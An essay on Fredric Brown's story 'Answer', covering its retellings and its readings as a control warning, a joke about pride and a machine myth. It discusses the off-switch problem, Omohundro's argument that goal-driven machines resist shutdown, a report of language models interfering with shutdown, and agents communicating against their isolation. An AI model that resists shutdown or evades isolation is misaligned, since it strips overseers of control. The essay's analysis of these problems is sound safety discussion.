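Oliver's objection was old. In 1962 Ascher quoted a local newspaper that reassured readers worried about machines taking over that "one can always pull out the plug". Hawking could have answered with the point he had just made, that a machine able to outsmart people might also anticipate being unplugged. Instead he told a story, which has an obvious gap as an argument because computers don't control lightning.

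His version combines the reply from the joke with the ending from the story. Hawking, or whoever told it to him, must have known a version that descended fairly directly from Brown's text. But in Hawking's version the lightning hits the plug and nobody gets hurt, so the whole point is the off switch. Later reports repeated it without naming Brown. Flavorwire's *The Computer Believes It's God* retells it as Hawking's story. A blogger, in *There is now…*, calls it the best short story he has heard in a while, apparently unaware that it began as a published short story. In his retelling the lightning "fuses the power cord". Brown had used the word "fuse" but Hawking hadn't, so the blogger may have come across another version, or it may just be the natural word for what lightning does to a cable.

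Christof Koch opened an essay with the story fifteen years after Scott told the joke in a review of Koch's book. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, which first appeared in *Scientific American Mind* in September 2015, names Brown, summarises the ceremony and quotes the ending, including the lightning. Koch calls the story "prescient", then turns to the AI of his own day, which could recognise faces and play Atari games but was far from matching an ordinary person's general ability. Most of the essay reviews *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if machines surpassed that ability.

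Koch thinks Bostrom's basic theory deserves to be taken seriously. He quotes Good's sentence in full, including the condition about docility. He argues that the danger depends more on a machine's goals than on its intelligence. A fairly narrow program told to maximise investment returns might bet on industries that profit from war and then start one. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make people happy might wire electrodes into their brains. Rules such as Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm, don't settle hard cases. Koch asks whether a machine obeying that law ought to shut down polluting industries even if that caused a ten-year depression. People also disagree about which rules they would want a machine to follow. Koch disagrees with some of the book's larger assumptions, and finds it absurd to take for granted that a superintelligence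 would spread through the entire universe. He proposes studying human intelligence first, since it's the only kind anyone has to examine.

Almost none of this argument depends on "Answer", though opening with the story makes the essay more interesting. Koch returns to it once, as an example of the threatening outcomes that Bostrom wants to guard against. It isn't a very good example of his main point, because Brown never tells us the machine's goals.

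Silfer, in *Deus Est Machina*, uses the story in a similar way. He quotes Brown's long sentence about the switch and sets it beside the "singularity", the moment when the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts machine intelligence will rapidly surpass ours. He writes that the project ends badly, or perhaps well, "depending on your attitude toward machine rule."

Writing about AI usually uses the story as an illustration. Leaving aside a 2022 competition for short AI safety arguments, Hawking is the only one of these writers and speakers who uses it to answer an opponent. Clarke comes close by treating it as a possible forecast, but he takes his reasons from Good. Koch and Silfer use it to introduce a subject, and Chace just reprints it. These are only half a dozen cases, and there are surely others in books and on forums. The 2025 UNIVAC post draws no lesson about AI from the joke, nor does the newspaper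 that printed the story in September 2026.

### The "new" Italian translation

That newspaper was *il Giornale*, a Milan daily. On 27 September 2026 it published the story as *Quando l'uomo chiese al super elaboratore* ("When man asked the supercomputer"), translated by ChatGPT. The introduction gives the original title as "The Answer" instead of "Answer" and describes the story as "inedito in Italia" (previously unpublished in Italy).

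In fact Italians had been able to read the story for sixty-five years. Author Wars' entry for it lists Italian versions called "La risposta" from 1961 and 1965. The bibliography's *La risposta` entry names four books that carried the 1961 version, published by Einaudi, Mondadori and Corno. One of the Mondadori volumes is priced in euros, so it must have been on sale within the past twenty-five years or so. The bibliography is secondary and could contain mistakes, but a University of Ferrara lesson reprints the story in Carlo Fruttero's Italian translation and credits it to a 1982 Einaudi anthology.

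In some places ChatGPT's version is closer to Brown's than Fruttero's is. It keeps the relay that doesn't click, where Fruttero has valves and condensers that don't crackle. Its lightning throws Dwar Ev to the ground, which is close to Brown's "struck him down", while Fruttero's burns him to ashes, leaving no doubt that he dies. But ChatGPT also gives Dwar Reyn a firm voice that Brown never mentions, and it drops the word "single" from his remark that no single machine has been able to answer the question. Fruttero kept that word, which matters because it gives the story's only reason for expecting the joined machine to do better.

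In both translations, the lightning fixes the switch in place "per sempre" (for ever). Brown wrote only that it "fused the switch shut". ChatGPT may have taken the phrase from Fruttero's version or added it independently.

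## Three readings of the story and what divides them

Most writers on "Answer" read it as a warning about control or a joke about human pride. Recent work on AI and religion suggests a third reading, that the story is a modern myth in which fear of machines takes the form of a religion. Each reading explains some details better than the others do.

### A warning about control

The reading of the story as a warning rests on the order of events. The builders turn the machine on before asking it anything, so it already has all its power when they first find out what it is like. Their one safeguard is a switch that the machine can disable. Both would be mistakes even if the machine turned out to be harmless. The lightning also supports this reading, because it strikes Dwar Ev as he tries to turn the machine off, while Brown mentions no harm to Dwar Reyn, who asks the presumptuous question.

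People were already worrying about how to control thinking machines when Brown wrote. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game*, 2016). Three years later Brown described a machine that people couldn't turn off, though nothing suggests he had heard the talk.

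The only fear the story shows is of a machine that people can't stop. Nobody in it loses a job or fights a war, so Bustle, a popular magazine site, is too generous in crediting it with getting to "the heart of every fear mankind has about technology". As a warning, the story also explains little about what causes the danger. Brown doesn't even write that the machine sends the lightning; the reader infers it from the timing. An engineer could learn little from the story beyond testing first and keeping the switch somewhere safer.

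### A joke about human pride

An oracle in the ancient world was a priest or shrine that answered questions on behalf of a god, and in the old stories its answers often come true in ways the questioner never expected. Brown's characters build an oracle out of every computer they have. On television, they ask it whether there is a God rather than something practical, such as how to cure a disease. It answers yes, which they have just made true by building it.

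This reading explains the gold solder, the dozen cameras and the "honor" of the first question, all unnecessary in a warning. It also explains the lightning, a traditional punishment for offending the gods. The joke is consistent with Brown's "Etaoin Shrdlu" and "The Weapon", where clever men make trouble for themselves.

Silfer suggests that the joke is on people who await the singularity "in semireligious anticipation" or queue outside Apple shops at dawn, and he thinks they might not get it. He notes that people keep their phones charged, updated and always connected, and imagines an observer concluding that the phones run things. In his version of the joke, the owners serve their machines willingly, so no lightning is needed.

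If Brown were punishing pride, the obvious target would be Dwar Reyn, but the lightning hits Dwar Ev. Dwar Ev is arguably just as guilty, since he soldered the last connection and threw the switch. But he is also the only character who sees that something has gone wrong, and he is struck when he tries to undo it.

### A myth about machines

The anthropologist Beth Singler studies how people talk about AI in religious terms. Her *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020) cites the scholar Randall Reed, who reduces the God of monotheism to three characteristics: unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Reed finds that these easily fit common ideas of superintelligence. They also fit Brown's machine, which extends to every populated planet, combines the knowledge of every galaxy, and is defended by lightning when somebody threatens it. Believers usually add that God is good, a characteristic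 Brown leaves out.

Singler's own evidence is a collection of 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm". Some came from people whose videos had found an audience. The most popular reported the words of a driver for the taxi app Lyft who was having a good day. Many were jokes, but Singler argues that they still carry older religious ideas into the way people think about technology. She suggests that people may find it easier to imagine that an algorithm has a will when it affects their income and they can't see how it works.

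In Farsight's interview *Deus in Machina*, Singler says that "God-like" AI depends on a very simple picture of a god, drawn mainly from Western European Protestantism. She also recalls the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who founded a church devoted to AI. He said that an AI god wouldn't be a god of thunder and lightning, but that anything able to do everything a god does would in effect be one. Brown did give his machine lightning, perhaps because a reader needs to recognise a god within one sentence.

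James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a more political argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He thinks forecasts of superintelligence work as prophecy and serve the people who make them. Company leaders warn of catastrophe while building the systems they warn about, which makes them look like indispensable guardians and helps justify enormous investment and light regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians neglect people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant software surveillance. He compares the theory of superintelligence to medieval theology, "brilliant and intricate" but cut off from real systems, though he grants that it clarified some questions about control.

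O'Sullivan names Asimov, Clarke and William Gibson among the sources of these ideas, but not Brown, and Singler's article sets science fiction aside. Both write about the image of a machine god more broadly, so applying their work to "Answer" is an inference. *Deus ex Machina*, an essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School, does discuss Brown. It groups his machine with AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", as an "omniscient" digital deity, and argues that in a fictional world too vast for human minds, a machine that can take in all the data is "a kind of god".

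There is good evidence that people borrow from religion when they talk about AI. In Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the 2010s, a future AI tortures everyone who failed to help create it. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* (August 2026) compares it with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet. The writer Sam Harris, who is worried about AI, says in Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* that we "seem to be in the process of building a God".

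But a fear can have a religious form and still be justified. Someone who describes a real flood in terms of Noah's is still in danger. Reed makes a similar point, that a superintelligent machine might acquire godlike power. Singler answers that Reed underrates how far such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture, and that fiction slips into them. That is a good reason to examine the scenarios closely, but it doesn't show that they are false. O'Sullivan's argument about money and power applies better to some of the people who might retell the story now than to Brown, an atheist selling a book of short stories.

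### Whether joining computers makes a mind

Brown's machine acquires its powers when somebody connects its parts. The internet offers a test of whether connection alone can do this. *ASI as the New God* (Uyar, 2024) reports that the internet had 5.35 billion users in January 2024, about two-thirds of humanity. No single mind has appeared. The network carries messages between machines, but connecting them doesn't give them a shared purpose. Today's AI systems learned from text on the internet, but people had to build and train them.

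However, the test is slightly unfair to Brown. Dwar Reyn says no single cybernetics machine has been able to answer his question, which implies that people have been asking them. Joining machines that can already answer questions might have a different effect from joining ordinary computers. In a closer case, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Agents that cooperate like this resemble an organisation more than a single mind.

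An organisation may be enough for superintelligence, though. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), says that collective superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In Scientific American, Koch reports that Bostrom also counts a team of geniuses as a superintelligence, and that the form makes little difference to the risk as long as the AI can outthink people. Brown was probably wrong that connecting computers is enough to make a mind. His warning would still hold, since a group of machines could be hard to stop even without forming a single mind.

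### Power and goals

Brown doesn't say what his machine's goals are, though Koch considers an AI's goals the main source of danger. In one of Koch's examples, a narrow military AI connected to nuclear missiles launches a first strike because it calculates that waiting would kill more of its own side's citizens. It is dangerous because its goal was badly chosen and people gave it the missiles, even though it isn't superintelligent and has no wish to be a god.

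The example shows that goals matter but aren't enough on their own, since the same program without missiles could do little harm. Singler cites Bostrom's view that intelligence and goodness are separate, so a machine could have any combination of the two. If he is right, nobody can infer from the supercalculator's knowledge whether it is kind or cruel. In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the physicist Freeman Dyson goes further, saying that what a mind would choose to do once it controlled the universe is a theological question, which people can't hope to answer definitively.

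People could also hand over the power themselves. Uyar imagines a superintelligence that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others. It then produces a list of a hundred people to kill for the good of future generations. Uyar fears that the public and its leaders would assume the machine knew something they didn't. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy", with technical experts as priests. Such a machine wouldn't need to declare itself God, because people would already treat it as infallible. Uyar's scenario is speculative too, but it requires only misplaced trust, which is much more plausible than the lightning from a clear sky in Brown's story.

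### Whether the change comes without warning

Koch suggests that a superintelligence might arrive without any signal like the sonic boom people heard when the X-1 aircraft broke the sound barrier over California in 1947. Shermer (2017), a sceptic about AI catastrophe, expects plenty of warning. He quotes a long chain of conditions that would all have to hold for catastrophe, the last being that "we fail to pull the plug", and argues that slow progress leaves time to add checks at each stage. He also quotes Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off.

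The part about slow progress is out of date. According to a METR progress report (2026), by June 2026 AI agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. But the report also supports Schmidt on one point, since it shows people measuring the change as it happens.

Brown's characters easily notice the danger, and Dwar Ev does exactly what Schmidt recommends, but he discovers the danger too late. A steady trend in measured abilities helps only if people recognise the danger while the switch still works. The story is not evidence of how much time they would have with a real machine.

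### Why a machine would guard its switch

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine doesn't need a built-in survival instinct to resist being switched off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If so, the missing motive in "Answer" matters less than it seems to. Even if the supercalculator's only goal were to answer questions, it would have a reason to stop Dwar Ev from switching it off.

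Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is a problem for machines that take their goals as given. They propose a different kind of machine, which tries to do what a person values but is unsure what that is. It has three options. It can act at once and bypass her, it can switch itself off, or it can tell her its plan and wait. If she then presses the switch, the machine learns that the plan was probably a bad one. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

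Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to the person, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E is the average over everything the machine thinks possible. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits for a person who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone, and its own goal gives it reason to do so without any special rule about obedience.

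The advantage shrinks as the machine's confidence increases, and it can become a disadvantage if the person makes mistakes. The last column below assumes that she judges correctly 80% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
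| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With these payoffs, a machine that leans towards acting gains by waiting for a person's decision only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the machine's confidence that it should act. Once the machine is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect judge and loses by waiting for anyone else. Sometimes people would want a machine that doesn't wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

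The paper also distinguishes a person's decision to switch a machine off, which carries information about what she wants, from a random event such as lightning, which doesn't. In Brown's story the lightning hits the person instead, just before he can provide that information.

A machine built on the paper's plan should treat Dwar Ev's leap as evidence that it has made a mistake. Brown's machine might not, because its knowledge of every galaxy could make it certain about what is good for people, and then it would have nothing to learn from a frightened man who has heard it speak six words. Treating the leap as evidence of a mistake also assumes that the machine is trying to serve people, which Brown never says. A machine with some other goal would take the leap only as a sign that somebody was about to stop it.

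Later papers have kept the result but shown that it is delicate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it as a fine balance, because a machine that is too sure of itself has less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person's judgement is imperfect, the machine leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain.

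Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness. In their model, the machine can learn what the person wants only from what she does with the switch. A machine with other sources of information might first disable the switch, then study what she wants and decide for itself. Their proposal is therefore a promising design, but it doesn't guarantee how the machines people actually build will behave. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, reported that some language models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down.

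### Whether a parable is a fair argument

In 2022 a competition offered $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and one-liners meant to persuade policymakers, technology executives and researchers that AI safety matters. In one entry, marked as adapted from Brown and intended for policymakers, someone asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whether there is a God, and Siri replies, "There is now."

One commenter liked the concept but thought it might be "too weird" for policymakers to take seriously. Another thought that many policymakers might picture an advanced AI flying to the centre of the galaxy to fight God. Both were guessing, but the worry is reasonable, because a religious listener could easily hear the line as an insult or a claim about theology and miss the point about machines.

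One critic made a more serious complaint about the competition itself, objecting that it paid for arguments designed to convince people rather than to be true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. The organisers replied that they would reject misleading entries and wanted arguments that were both sound and effective. Others suggested prizes for refutations, or for the best arguments against AI risk. A supporter answered that the aim was to spread a conclusion, not to debate it.

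The complaint applies to parables in general. Brown chose to make the machine hostile and to stop Dwar Ev from reaching the switch in time, so neither event is evidence about what real machines will do. O'Sullivan would add that people who hear speculative scenarios often enough come to treat them as destiny.

A parable can still be a fair reply to someone who has overlooked a possibility. When Oliver asked Hawking why he couldn't just unplug a dangerous robot, the story gave Oliver a case in which unplugging comes too late. It couldn't show that the case was likely. Hawking would have needed something like Omohundro's argument for that. The Siri entry doesn't even raise the possibility, because it leaves out the attempt to switch the machine off. The attempt could have been included, since the entry used nine words and the rules allowed one-liners of up to 25.
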